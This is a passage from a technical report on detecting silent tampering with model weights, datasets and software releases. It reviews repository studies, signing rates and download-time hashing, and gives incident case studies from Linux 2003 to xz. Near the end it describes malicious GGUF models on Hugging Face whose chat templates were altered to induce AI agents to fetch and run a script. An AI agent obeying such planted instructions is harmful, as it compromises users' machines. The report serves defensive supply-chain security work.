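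Commit times also suggest that much of the activity is publishers setting up their repositories. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of models had fewer than five commits. The median gap between commits was 27 minutes, but the mean was 52.6 days, so some changes came months after the previous one. Late changes matter more for detecting tampering because by then people have tested the model and may have stopped checking it.

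Few publishers used tags to mark stable versions. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, analysed over 200,000 commits to more than 50,000 models and found about 1,200 tagged releases, so at most about one model in 40 had one.

A model's version number was little help in telling what had changed. Ajibode's team compared models whose names had a whole number, such as "v2", with those that had a decimal, such as "v2.1", and found no significant difference in the kinds of change made.

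None of these studies tried to distinguish owners' updates from intruders' changes, so they don't measure how often tampering happens. They do show that unannounced changes are common. Comparing the hashes in a repository's history shows whether a weight file changed, but if a monitor raised an alarm at every change, most alarms would come from publishers fixing their own uploads.

### Drift between Hugging Face and GitHub

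Many developers keep their training code and documentation on GitHub and their weights on Hugging Face. A user who is suspicious of a change on one site might look for an explanation on the other. In *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) studied how well the two sites stay synchronized, using 325 families of language models with 904 models in total.

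In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on GitHub and Hugging Face overlapped little and came after long delays. Often one site was inactive while work continued on the other. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face.

One example is an Indonesian version of BERT. Its Hugging Face repository opened on 23 June 2020 and had no activity until 22 September. Over the summer, the developer corrected model names on GitHub, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. When work on the Hugging Face repository resumed, it received only a few of these updates.

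The study compared the timing of changes but not the contents, so it can't show how many pairs of repositories contradicted each other. But with delays this long, a discrepancy between the two sites is probably due to a neglected page. The researchers recommend that publishers link each set of weights to a specific commit of the code on GitHub. This would also improve security if the GitHub page listed the weights' digests, because a thief with only the Hugging Face login couldn't change both the weights and the digests.

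### What publishers and users check

Two surveys in April and May 2026 asked people how they choose models and trace their origins. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* reports answers from 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face and 95 who use them in software on GitHub. The percentages it reports are rough because about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users replied, and the researchers picked many of the invitees for their recent activity.

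About 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. This affects anyone who downloads a converted file. If a volunteer quantises a model that someone else fine-tuned (trained further for a particular task), the immediate parent is the fine-tuned model. The original developer's release, which is the most likely to have a trustworthy digest, is one generation further back.

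The survey respondents also rated how important ten kinds of information were in choosing a model. Among users, 40.3% called the model's size critical, 37.5% its documentation and 12.5% a known organisation behind it. The list didn't include signatures or digests, so the answers don't show how much people would value them. When documentation was missing, users looked on other platforms, tested the model themselves or relied on the community's opinion.

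### How many signatures are valid

Users could check signatures to identify which unannounced changes came from the publisher. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) measured how often publishers' existing signatures were valid.

| Registry | What people sign | The registry's approach | Valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Container images (packaged software) | Provides its own signing tool | All |
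| Maven | Java packages | Requires signatures | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | Has played signing down | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Individual commits | No position | 20.2% |

An invalid signature is rarely a sign of an attack. Keys expire, publishers revoke them, and some publishers never release the public key that users need. But if four out of five signatures fail for these reasons, users will learn to ignore failures, including any caused by a real attack.

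The Hugging Face signatures also protect less than a signature on a whole release would. Each covers one commit, and a repository can mix signed and unsigned commits, so a user may have a file that no signature covers. OpenSSF Model Signing, described earlier, is a separate system that covers a model's files together.

Schorlemmer's team also studied what leads publishers to sign. Almost all Maven packages have signatures because Maven requires them, and signing on PyPI declined when the registry gave it less emphasis. Well-known attacks and new security standards had no visible effect. Publishers who had signed once usually kept signing. The team couldn't assign publishers to registries at random, so other differences between the registries may explain part of the pattern. For example, Java developers uploading to Maven are more used to strict rules than hobbyists sharing a model. Still,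 the results suggest that a requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing more than another warning about attacks would.

Docker Hub, which had a perfect score, relies on a service run alongside the registry to create and store the signing material. This makes mistakes unlikely, but users have to trust that nobody has broken into the service.

Version 1.0 of the model-signing tool came out in April 2025. The clearest example of adoption since then is NVIDIA's signed catalogue, NGC. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face since the release. NVIDIA's catalogue shows that a large company can sign at scale, but it is weak evidence about the volunteers who make most quantised copies.

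### Checking at download, and what it costs

Signing helps only if the user's software checks the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* explains why companies' servers mostly don't check it. Kubernetes can check a program before starting it, because the request to run the program can include its digest. A request to run a model usually gives only a location, such as a Hugging Face repository, and separate software downloads the files after Kubernetes has finished its checks. If somebody has replaced the files at that location, the server starts and loads the replacements.

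The paper proposes putting the check in the download software of KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. An operator would list the expected digest or signer, and the server would not start if the files didn't match. KServe's developers were still reviewing this proposal when the paper appeared in July 2026.

The time hashing adds depends mainly on when the software computes the digest. Hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while rereading them afterwards added up to 53%. The paper's largest test model, at 140 gigabytes, took 40.7 minutes to download. For a download of that length, 0.1% is about two and a half seconds and 53% is more than 20 minutes.

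The paper also reports tests of models packaged as container images, which Kubernetes can keep on a server and identify by digest. Starting another copy of the 140-gigabyte model on a server that already had the image took 11.7 seconds, though the first download could take twice as long as an ordinary one. Operators who haven't adopted digests for security may switch to these images for the faster starts, and they would then have a digest for each model. Checking tools still need extra configuration to handle the images.

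KServe's design checks the file during the download but not again, so another program on the same server could alter it before the model loads. Gan and Ghodsi instead check the weights as they enter the GPU's memory. They report that hashing GPT-2 XL, a model with about 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and that their GPU method was up to 269 times faster than the usual approach for models and 180 times faster for datasets. At that speed, a company could check a model every time it loads.

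Researchers who want this protection today mostly have to build it themselves. The experiments in *ASCENT* (2026), a paper on helping language models handle long texts, load every model from a fixed Hugging Face revision. The programs hash the weight files before each use and stop if a digest doesn't match. For several models, the team recorded the size and SHA-256 digest of each weight file in advance. These digests don't cover the tokenizer and chat template, which rely on the fixed revision alone. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) treats the lack of a fixed version as a program fault and recommends recording the version with the results of each run.

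### Dependence on one host

Most of these measurements concern Hugging Face because so much open-weight AI is distributed through it. When NVIDIA announced that it would buy Hugging Face, NVIDIA's chief executive reported that the site had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In February 2026, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* found 169,314 applications on GitHub whose code explicitly loads a Hugging Face model. There seems to be no public figure for the site's share of all model downloads.

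Google's Kaggle, Alibaba's ModelScope and the ONNX Model Zoo also host models, but they aren't full mirrors of Hugging Face. A model appears on them only if somebody uploads it, and that person may have taken the files from Hugging Face, perhaps after someone changed them. Nobody seems to maintain a public list of large mirrors and their owners, so a user who wanted to sample twenty independent copies, as in the calculations on collusion, would have to find the holders one at a time.

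NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep it open to every model builder and chip maker. In October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report summarised in Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). On 4 December the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

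The Justice Department's questions are about competition, but the purchase would also affect checks that compare copies of a model. Huang describes NVIDIA as the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models there. Today, if NVIDIA publishes a model both there and in its own catalogue, users can compare copies held by two companies. After the purchase, NVIDIA would own both sources as well as publish the model. Matching files would still help rule out tampering by an outsider who had broken into only one of the services, but not by NVIDIA itself or by someone with access to both.

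### Relabelled US health datasets

The clearest measurement of silent changes to published data comes from US government health datasets. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, *The Lancet*, 2025) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs dataset on veterans' use of health care in 2021. The dataset was published in 2022 and did not change until 5 March 2025, when "gender" became "sex" in a column title and in the dataset's title and description. On 1 May, its change log was still empty.

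Freilich and Kesselheim could find such changes because federal law requires agencies to keep lists describing their datasets, and the Internet Archive had saved earlier versions. The datasets came from Veterans Affairs, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Department of Health and Human Services. The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025) explains that they compared the current and archived wording in Microsoft Word and went through the differences by hand.

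They included 232 datasets. Mather (2025), in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, quotes the main results:

| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Substantially altered | 114 of 232 (49%) |
| "Gender" replaced by "sex" | 106 of the 114 (93%) |
| Change to categories, such as column headers | 89 of the 114 (78%) |
| Change to descriptions, such as tags | 25 of the 114 (22%) |
| Change logged or otherwise indicated | 15 of the 114 (13%) |

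Euronews (2025) reports that all 232 datasets had been edited between late January and late March 2025, so the 49% is a share of edited datasets, not of all federal health datasets. Many others had no archived copy and could not be compared. Sampling only edited datasets has less effect on the disclosure figure, which covers only datasets with a substantial change, although datasets without archived copies might have followed a different pattern.

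The study also doesn't show that anyone altered the numbers, because Freilich and Kesselheim compared only the words. The numbers may be unchanged in a relabeled dataset, or altered in one whose wording stayed the same. A new label can mislead researchers even if the numbers are unchanged. Sex usually refers to biological characteristics and gender to social roles and identity, so a column headed "sex" misdescribes answers to a survey question about gender. In a quarter of the altered datasets, though, the change made the descriptions more consistent, because they had previously used both words for the same data.

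The agencies issued no statements confirming or explaining the changes. The timing fits a presidential directive of 20 January that told agencies to use "sex" instead of "gender". Only 4% of the changes were made in late January, and 72% were made in March. If the agencies made the edits themselves, as seems likely, a signature would not have exposed the edits, because an agency can validly sign its own new version. A transparency log would have shown that a new version existed and when it appeared, but a reader would still have needed the old text to learn what had changed.

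For the same reason, Freilich and Kesselheim needed the archived text and not only a list of old digests. Comparing digests would have flagged every edited file, including the 118 datasets in which they found no substantial alteration. Their results are some evidence of how often a mismatch matters, but they come from a period of unusual political pressure and shouldn't be applied to model repositories.

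Other groups have since made many more copies. The Journalist's Resource lists more than a dozen archives and tracking projects, including one at Harvard that released over 311,000 federal datasets collected in 2024 and 2025. Copies made after an edit contain only the new label. PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* suggests that researchers save the files they plan to analyse and regularly check some of them against archived versions.

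### Routine audits in archives

Archives also audit their own copies, typically by checking each stored file against the digest they recorded when the file arrived. The archived descriptions of the health datasets would have passed this check throughout, because only the government's copies changed. Finding the changes required comparing the archive with the live source.

Archives publish little about how often their routine audits find damage. The most useful evidence is the sample of CLOCKSS polls described earlier, the vast majority of which ended in complete agreement. That is reassuring about storage in a well-run archive, but there are no comparable public results for mirrors of open-weight models, so users can't yet tell how often an old copy of a model would be damaged.

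## Tampering that an independent copy or a public log exposed

In at least five documented incidents, somebody exposed tampering by checking a release against evidence that the culprit did not control. One involved Linux source code, three involved software downloads, and one involved website certificates. These incidents can't show how often such checks succeed, because cases where nobody made a comparison go unreported, but they show how long detection took and what it depended on.

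### Linux, 2003

In 2003 developers kept the main copy of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in a system called BitKeeper. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* explains that developers who disliked BitKeeper could use a second copy of the code in another system, CVS.

On 4 November somebody got into the server that held the CVS copy and altered one file. Larry McVoy, who ran the company behind BitKeeper, reported the change the next day in *BK2CVS problem* (McVoy, 2003). He listed three false entries in the file's history, all dated within 22 minutes of each other and made under the login of David Miller, a trusted kernel developer. The first entry added two lines that looked like a routine check on the user's identity. They contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so the code made the user the administrator instead of testing whether they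 were.

McVoy's company, BitMover, produced the CVS copy on its own machines before transferring it to the public server, so it held a version that the intruder couldn't reach. Every night a script computed checksums of the files in both places and emailed the staff if any differed. McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*, describes setting up the comparison that August because people had complained of out-of-date files, not to catch attackers. The August version took 13 minutes to run and relied partly on an old checksum that a careful attacker could have matched by adjusting the file, but the intruder apparently didn't know that anyone was comparing the copies.

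McVoy said that BitMover found and corrected the change in less than 24 hours. But the script could only report a difference, and McVoy at first told the kernel mailing list that it was "not a big deal". Twelve minutes later, Dharm (2003) asked what the changed lines were. About two hours after the first report, another reader, Chad Kitching, recognised them as a backdoor, and McVoy admitted missing it. Ladd (2003) quotes the exchange.

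Without the nightly check, the altered file would probably have stayed on the server until a genuine edit replaced it. McVoy later warned that a developer working from the CVS copy could have submitted the two lines in an ordinary patch. The intruder never reached the main copy, so the backdoor would still have had to get past whoever reviewed that patch. If it had, Dilger (2003) thought it might have taken "a good while to find".

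### vsftpd, 2011

vsftpd is a file-transfer server. In the summer of 2011, somebody replaced version 2.3.4 on its official download site with a copy that gave control of the server to anyone who logged in with a smiley face in the user name. This was silent tampering in the strict sense, because the file kept its name and version number.

Chris Evans, who wrote vsftpd, had signed the genuine file in February, and people who had downloaded it since then still had their copies. On 3 July somebody alerted Evans, who checked the signature on the altered download and found it invalid, according to a post quoted in *vsftpd in the news* (Shnurapet, 2011). His check confirmed the tampering, but the person who alerted him may have discovered it another way.

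A second comparison, which included a copy made after the change, helped to establish how long the altered file had been available. The file carried the date of the genuine release, 15 February, which suggested that the backdoor had been on the site for four and a half months. A security developer known as Solar Designer (2011) doubted this because he had downloaded a copy on 2 March that passed the signature check and had no backdoor. The security researcher HD Moore then found the altered file on a mirror in Namibia. The mirror's folder had last changed on 1 July, so Solar Designer concluded that the swap had happened on 30 June or 1 July, and Moore (2011) accepted this. The altered file had therefore been available for about two or three days.

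The damage would probably have been limited even without the alert. Help Net Security's *Backdoor in the latest version of vsftpd* called it nearly certain that any major redistributor would notice. A bug report at Gentoo, a version of Linux that stores a digest for each program it installs, gives some support for this. Gentoo's digest for vsftpd had not changed in six weeks and matched the genuine file, so the altered one would have failed the check. Solar Designer also searched the web for the altered file's digest and found it only in coverage of the incident, not in any distributor's file lists.

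People who downloaded directly from the official site had no such protection unless they checked the signature themselves. Some packagers weren't sure whether their own systems did. Shnurapet wrote to ask the developers of Fedora, another version of Linux, whether their process verified signatures at all.

### Symantec, 2015 and 2017

Certificate logs exposed a different kind of wrongdoing, in which a company issued new certificates under other people's names without altering any file. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, one of Symantec's certificate brands, issued a precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required authorities to log this type of certificate, which involves extra identity checks, since the start of that year. The precertificate therefore appeared in logs run by Google and DigiCert, where Google's staff found it. *Improved Digital Certificate Security*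 (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery four days after Thawte issued the precertificate.

Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates covering five organisations. According to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015), Google then found several more that Symantec had missed, using only the public logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

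Symantec had been issuing test certificates long before the google.com precertificate. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates them from April 2009 to September 2015, although those for unregistered domains broke no industry rule until April 2014. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward. Sleevi thought wider logging might have exposed the problem sooner.

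The second round began on 19 January 2017, when Andrew Ayer of SSLMate searched the logs and posted a list of suspicious certificates from several authorities. Some came from CrossCert, a Korean company that Symantec allowed to approve certificates on its behalf. Investigators eventually confirmed 127 improper CrossCert certificates, the earliest from 2010.

Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise its partners, and Mozilla's account lists several reasons why these missed the problem. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and the audit didn't cover every set of certificates it could issue. CrossCert's employees could also override warnings in Symantec's system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. The logs recorded the certificates themselves, so an outsider could find the bad ones without access to either company.

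Google decided to stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates in two stages. *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) said that certificates issued before June 2016 would lose Chrome's trust in about April 2018, and nearly all the rest that October. Symantec had been required to log all its new certificates from June 2016, so the certificates that outsiders could inspect stayed trusted longer. Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert.

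Without the logs, Google would probably never have learned of the google.com precertificate. Symantec said that no test certificate had left its network, but Mozilla replied that some had, because Symantec's systems had submitted them to the public logs. Neither Google nor Mozilla describes anyone using the certificates to impersonate a website, so the logs mainly exposed poor controls at Symantec that could have enabled such an attack.

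### Codecov, 2021

Codecov measures how much of a program its tests cover. Customers' automated systems typically downloaded and ran a Codecov script, the Bash Uploader, each time they tested their software. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a storage key inside software that Codecov distributed publicly, and used it to alter the script on Codecov's download server. The altered script collected the settings of the machine it ran on, which often include passwords and access keys.

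Codecov also published the script's SHA-256 digest on GitHub. The stolen key gave the attacker no access to GitHub, so the digest there stayed correct. On 1 April 2021 a customer computed the digest of the downloaded script, saw that it didn't match the one on GitHub, and emailed Codecov's security address. Codecov corrected the script immediately.

The alteration had begun on 31 January, according to *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Detection took 60 days. Anyone could have made the comparison on the first day, but few people may have known how. Codecov later confirmed that the customer had followed a method in its documentation, but admitted that it had not documented the method properly. Codecov then took another two weeks to notify affected customers, who until then had no reason to change passwords that the attacker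 might already hold.

Without that customer, Codecov might not have discovered the tampering until somebody traced a stolen password back to the company. It had no alert for changes to the stored script and added one only afterwards.

### Ultralytics, 2024

The Ultralytics incident of December 2024 is the closest of the five to AI models, although the attacker did not alter any weights. Ultralytics makes YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that people run through a Python package. The attacker interfered with the automated process that builds the package and uploads it to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 downloaded a cryptocurrency miner whenever a user loaded a YOLO model. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), a security advisory, confirms that the malicious code was in the PyPI files but not in the public source code on GitHub.

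A developer who uses the name "metrizable" exposed the tampering by comparing the Ultralytics package on PyPI with the GitHub repository and posting a warning about the difference, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. This was more like a rebuild check than a comparison of copies, because every copy of version 8.3.41 contained the malicious code.

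At about the same time, users noticed their processors suddenly running at full capacity, and Snyk, a security company, reports that Google Colab, a service for running code online, began flagging suspicious activity within hours. Cryptocurrency mining is conspicuous, so somebody would soon have noticed this attack without any comparison. A less noticeable payload, such as one that stole passwords, might have gone undetected for as long as Codecov's did.

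The maintainers confirmed that version 8.3.41 was malicious, but the next version came from the same compromised process and was malicious too. Two days later the attacker released versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which were each available for about eight hours. In all, the malicious packages were online for more than 12 hours, according to Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*.

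Public logs helped explain the attack but did not prevent it. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how investigators used Sigstore's log and attestations, which are signed statements of which process published each file. The entries for the first two bad versions showed that they had come through the project's normal build process. This ruled out a stolen upload password and led investigators to the files that the process reused between builds. The next two bad versions had no attestations and matched no activity in the source code, because the attacker had uploaded them with an old access token that nobody had revoked.

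An installer that required attestations would therefore have rejected the second pair and accepted the first. No common installer required them at the time, so users could install all four.

Until 2026, an attacker with a project's PyPI login could add a new file to a release that people had trusted for years. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), and says it knows of nobody having used this method to tamper with a release. Hugging Face's "main" branch has no equivalent protection.

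### What successful detection depended on

| What changed | Evidence outside the culprit's control | Who made the comparison | Time before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux source code | The copy on BitMover's machines | A nightly script | Less than a day |
| vsftpd download | The author's signature and older downloads | The author, after an alert | Two or three days |
| Certificate for google.com | Certificate logs | Google's staff | At most four days |
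| Symantec's other test certificates | Certificate logs | Google's staff, then Symantec | Up to six years |
| CrossCert's certificates | Certificate logs | An independent researcher | Up to seven years |
| Codecov's script | A digest on GitHub | One customer | 60 days |
| Ultralytics package | The source code on GitHub | One developer | About a day |

Whether the attacker could alter the evidence mattered more than its age. The evidence usually existed before the change, as with the vsftpd copy downloaded in March. BitMover constantly refreshed its private copy, but that copy was still useful because the intruder had reached only the public server. If Codecov had stored the digest beside the script, the attacker could have replaced both. In the Ultralytics case, the package and the source would have matched if the attacker had also put the malicious code into the GitHub repository.

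The google.com precertificate had no older version to compare against. Google spotted it because it knew which certificates it had requested. A model publisher reading a transparency log would likewise know which entries were its own.

Someone also had to make the comparison, and the delays suggest that tampering is found sooner when comparisons are routine. The Linux check ran every night, whether or not anyone was suspicious. Codecov's digest was also available, but customers had to choose to check it.

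Tampering with a popular release tends to be reported sooner because more people download it. If one downloader in a thousand checks the digest and reports a mismatch, the first report comes, on average, at about the thousandth download. That would take under three hours for a model with 10,000 downloads a day, but 100 days for a quantised copy with ten downloads a day. A single institution that checked the quantised copy's files every night would find the change within a day, as long as the host served it the same files as everyone else.

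Once somebody found a mismatch, the outcome depended on whether it reached people who could understand and correct it. McVoy could restore the file, but he needed Kitching, a reader of the mailing list, to recognise the backdoor from two lines of code. Nobody could read a few million altered weights that way, so a mismatch in a model would have to go to the publisher, who could at least say whether the change was deliberate.

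Exposure doesn't necessarily prevent a repeat. Hicks makes this point about published information in general, and Symantec is an example. In March 2016, months after the first scandal, the company issued six more improper test certificates. It changed its practices only when the browser makers, who could stop trusting its certificates, set a deadline. Hugging Face could put similar pressure on the owner of a repository, but nobody has comparable power over a careless host.

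Correcting the release also doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Codecov could email its customers, and McVoy could ask CVS users to delete one file and fetch it again. A model host would have a harder time reaching its users, since people can download most public models without an account and may pass the files on.

### Whether anyone has caught altered weights

None of the five incidents involved someone changing the weights of a well-known model under its original name, so they don't show whether anyone has ever caught such a change by comparison. Researchers have caught at least one change to datasets, the relabelling of US health data, by using archived copies.

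A lack of reports of tampered weights would be weak evidence that no one has tampered with any. Publishers often change their files unannounced, so a user who noticed a new digest would probably assume the publisher had updated the file. An owner who found an intruder's change might also restore the old files without telling anyone.

The lack of reports would be stronger evidence against tampering with the most famous models. Many people keep copies of these, and if an intruder used a stolen login to replace the weights, the repository's history would show a new revision. Someone would probably have noticed a crude replacement that lasted for months. The lack of reports is only weak evidence against tampering with an obscure model, a change that lasted an afternoon, or a doctored file that the host sent to only one person.

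## Cases that copies and logs missed or could not settle

Tampering can stay hidden for months even when the evidence is public. People discovered the cases below through other signs, such as an expired certificate or a slow login, or by checking a record that was already available. Other cases may still be undiscovered.

### Log entries that nobody read

Cloudflare runs a free service at the address 1.1.1.1, which millions of devices use to look up where websites are. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina entered them in the public certificate logs, so Cloudflare could have found the first one in February 2024. Cloudflare learned of them more than 18 months later, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

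Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its own systems. It had already revoked nine of the twelve certificates, five of them within 33 minutes, but Cloudflare first heard about them from outsiders. Somebody posted about the certificates on Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Over the next two days, Cloudflare received two reports through its security reporting channel, and its staff misjudged both. A message to a public mailing list about certificate logs finally alerted Cloudflare on 3 September, and within 84 minutes it had a list of nine of the certificates.

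Cloudflare was better placed than almost anyone to read the logs. It operates some of them, and it also runs a monitoring service that alerts customers to unexpected certificates. It gave three reasons for missing its own:

- The monitoring system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- The alerts lacked enough filtering, and Cloudflare has so many names and certificates that its staff couldn't keep up with checking them by hand.
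- Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare hadn't switched them on for all its domains.

The first was a gap in the software, but a company that publishes hundreds of models could easily repeat the other two. Nearly every log entry under its name would be genuine, so staff who have to review them all will eventually stop. A program could instead compare each logged digest with the company's internal list of releases and alert staff only when a digest isn't on it.

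The certificates were also logged partly by chance. Most software that connects to services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so it would have accepted these even if Fina had left them out. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". It found no sign that anyone had used the certificates to impersonate its service. An attacker would have needed to intercept the victim's traffic, and the victim's device would have had to trust Fina. Microsoft's software did so by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not.

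On 16 October 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, connected to it and got an error about an expired certificate, although every certificate on the server was up to date. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that somebody had diverted the service's traffic inside the networks of two hosting companies in Germany and obtained six certificates for its domains from Let's Encrypt, the first on 18 April. These allowed the interceptor to pose as the server and read or alter messages. The investigators confirmed that the interception had been going on since at least 21 July.

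All six certificates were in the public logs, where the investigators later found them using the search service crt.sh. An alert would have been easy to recognise because the service used only two genuine certificates and the false ones differed from them, for example by covering two domains that the operators kept separate. Apparently nobody had set up alerts, which ValdikSS recommended afterwards.

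Nobody had broken into the service's own machines, so the software, files and certificates on them looked normal. The only clues there were that one server had lost its connection for 19 seconds on 18 July, about when the interceptor obtained two of the certificates, and that incoming connections arrived visibly altered. A model publisher who checks only the files on its own computers would likewise miss a download altered between the host and the user.

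The interception came to light because the interceptor renewed the false certificate for one domain on 13 October but let the one for jabber.ru expire three days later. ValdikSS thought that German police had probably ordered the two companies to set up the interception, though neither company had given an adequate reply by the time the report came out. The operators could have learned from a log entry that somebody else held a certificate for their domain, but not who held it.

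### Mirrors and packages that spread the altered file

UnrealIRCd is software for running a chat server. In November 2009 somebody replaced version 3.2.8.1 on the project's download mirrors with a copy that let an outsider run any command on the server. The developers noticed seven months later, on 12 June 2010.

The UnrealIRCd developers had published the correct digests on two mailing lists when the version came out in April 2009. In the advisory, they noted that those digests still matched the genuine files and admitted that they should have checked all their mirrors regularly but hadn't. *A backdoor in UnrealIRCd* (Edge, 2010) slightly overstates the problem in saying that the project had given users no way to verify downloads, though few users would have searched a year-old email for a digest. The project had also stopped signing its releases, and resumed after the attack.

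Gentoo, the version of Linux that stores a digest for each program, failed to stop the altered file. It recorded its digest for UnrealIRCd on 14 November 2009. The UnrealIRCd project believed that downloads before 10 November were safe, so Gentoo had probably recorded the digest a few days too late. From then on, Gentoo's software accepted the file with the backdoor as the correct one. In the Gentoo (2010) bug report, someone complained that the digests exist to block exactly this kind of attack, and a Gentoo developer replied that they would have done so if Gentoo had recorded them before the attack.

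Duscheleit (2010), in *unrealircd 3.2.8.1-2 contains trojan / backdoor*, reported that Arch Linux, another Linux distribution, had also listed the altered file's digest in its package file. Comparing Gentoo's record with Arch's would not have revealed the change, because the two projects, though independent, had both taken the file from the same mirrors after it was altered. In the vsftpd case a year later, Gentoo had recorded its digest before the swap, so its check would have rejected the bad file.

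One participant in the Gentoo discussion still had an older list containing the correct digest. They first wrote that a mismatch with this list had revealed the backdoor, then apologised for giving bad information. It is therefore unclear who discovered the swap, or how.

A malicious Go package survived longer because Go's package distribution system worked as designed. Boychenko (2025), in *Go Supply Chain Attack*, reports that somebody added a backdoor to a copy of BoltDB, a popular database package, and published it under a very similar name. Google's mirror, which supplies Go packages to most programmers by default, stored a copy in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version's tag on GitHub to point to clean code. The mirror kept serving the stored copy, so people who installed the package through it got the backdoor even though the source on GitHub looked clean.

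The mirror was still serving the backdoored version when Boychenko, of the security company Socket, published the finding on 4 February 2025. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed the package as malicious the next day.

Go's public log didn't help because the first copy anyone requested was the malicious one, so the log recorded that copy and matched the mirror. A programmer who bypassed the mirror and fetched the clean code from GitHub would have received an error because the clean code didn't match the log. Witnesses wouldn't have helped either, since everyone saw the same log.

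Boychenko still considers permanent copies a net benefit, which seems right because they stop an attacker from quietly replacing a version that programmers already rely on. That is a more serious risk than a bad package that nobody can quietly correct. A scanner exposed this package by examining the code programmers actually install. Regularly comparing the mirror's copy with the source would also have revealed a difference to investigate. *Typosquat Supply Chain Attack Targets Go Developers* quotes a promise, made in reply to the finding, of automated comparisons with deps.dev, a public database of software packages.

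### A model removed from one host and left on another

On 26 November 2026, the security researcher Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that three of the models had chat templates changed to try to make AI agents download and run a script. The other two had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software loading the model never reads.

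The uploader also changed the two with the hidden program after publication. They were posted on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, which the uploader replaced on 26 November with ones that asked users to run a command that would start the program. The repositories kept their names, so this was silent tampering by their own owner. Comparing copies from 24 and 26 November would have revealed the new template, but these were little-known models from a new account, and probably nobody was comparing them. Düzgün found them by searching the files for suspicious content.

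By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. On the same day, Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found that a model from one of the two uploaders was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it showed 173 downloads. Cornelißen didn't need to download the model to check it, because Ollama publishes the SHA-256 digest of each model file, and this one matched the digest of a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis.

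Comparing digests identified the bad copy in seconds but didn't remove it. Hugging Face can disable a model only on its own site, and hosts have no shared list of digests to block. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Malspark, the website that published Düzgün's analysis, had listed the Ollama copy. Cornelißen checked two days after Malspark's report, and part of that time was a weekend, so Ollama may not have acted yet.

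A shared list would be cheap to run, though an uploader could evade it by changing one byte of the file.

### A package that nobody compared with its source

Most Linux systems include xz, a tool for compressing files. On 24 February 2024 one of its maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor that could give an attacker access through SSH, the usual system for logging in to remote computers. Another backdoored version followed on 9 March. Some of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test files, but the script that activated it was only in the packaged release.

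Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual and used too much processing power. He traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor to a public security mailing list on 29 March, five weeks after the first bad release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux rather than the stable ones that companies run.

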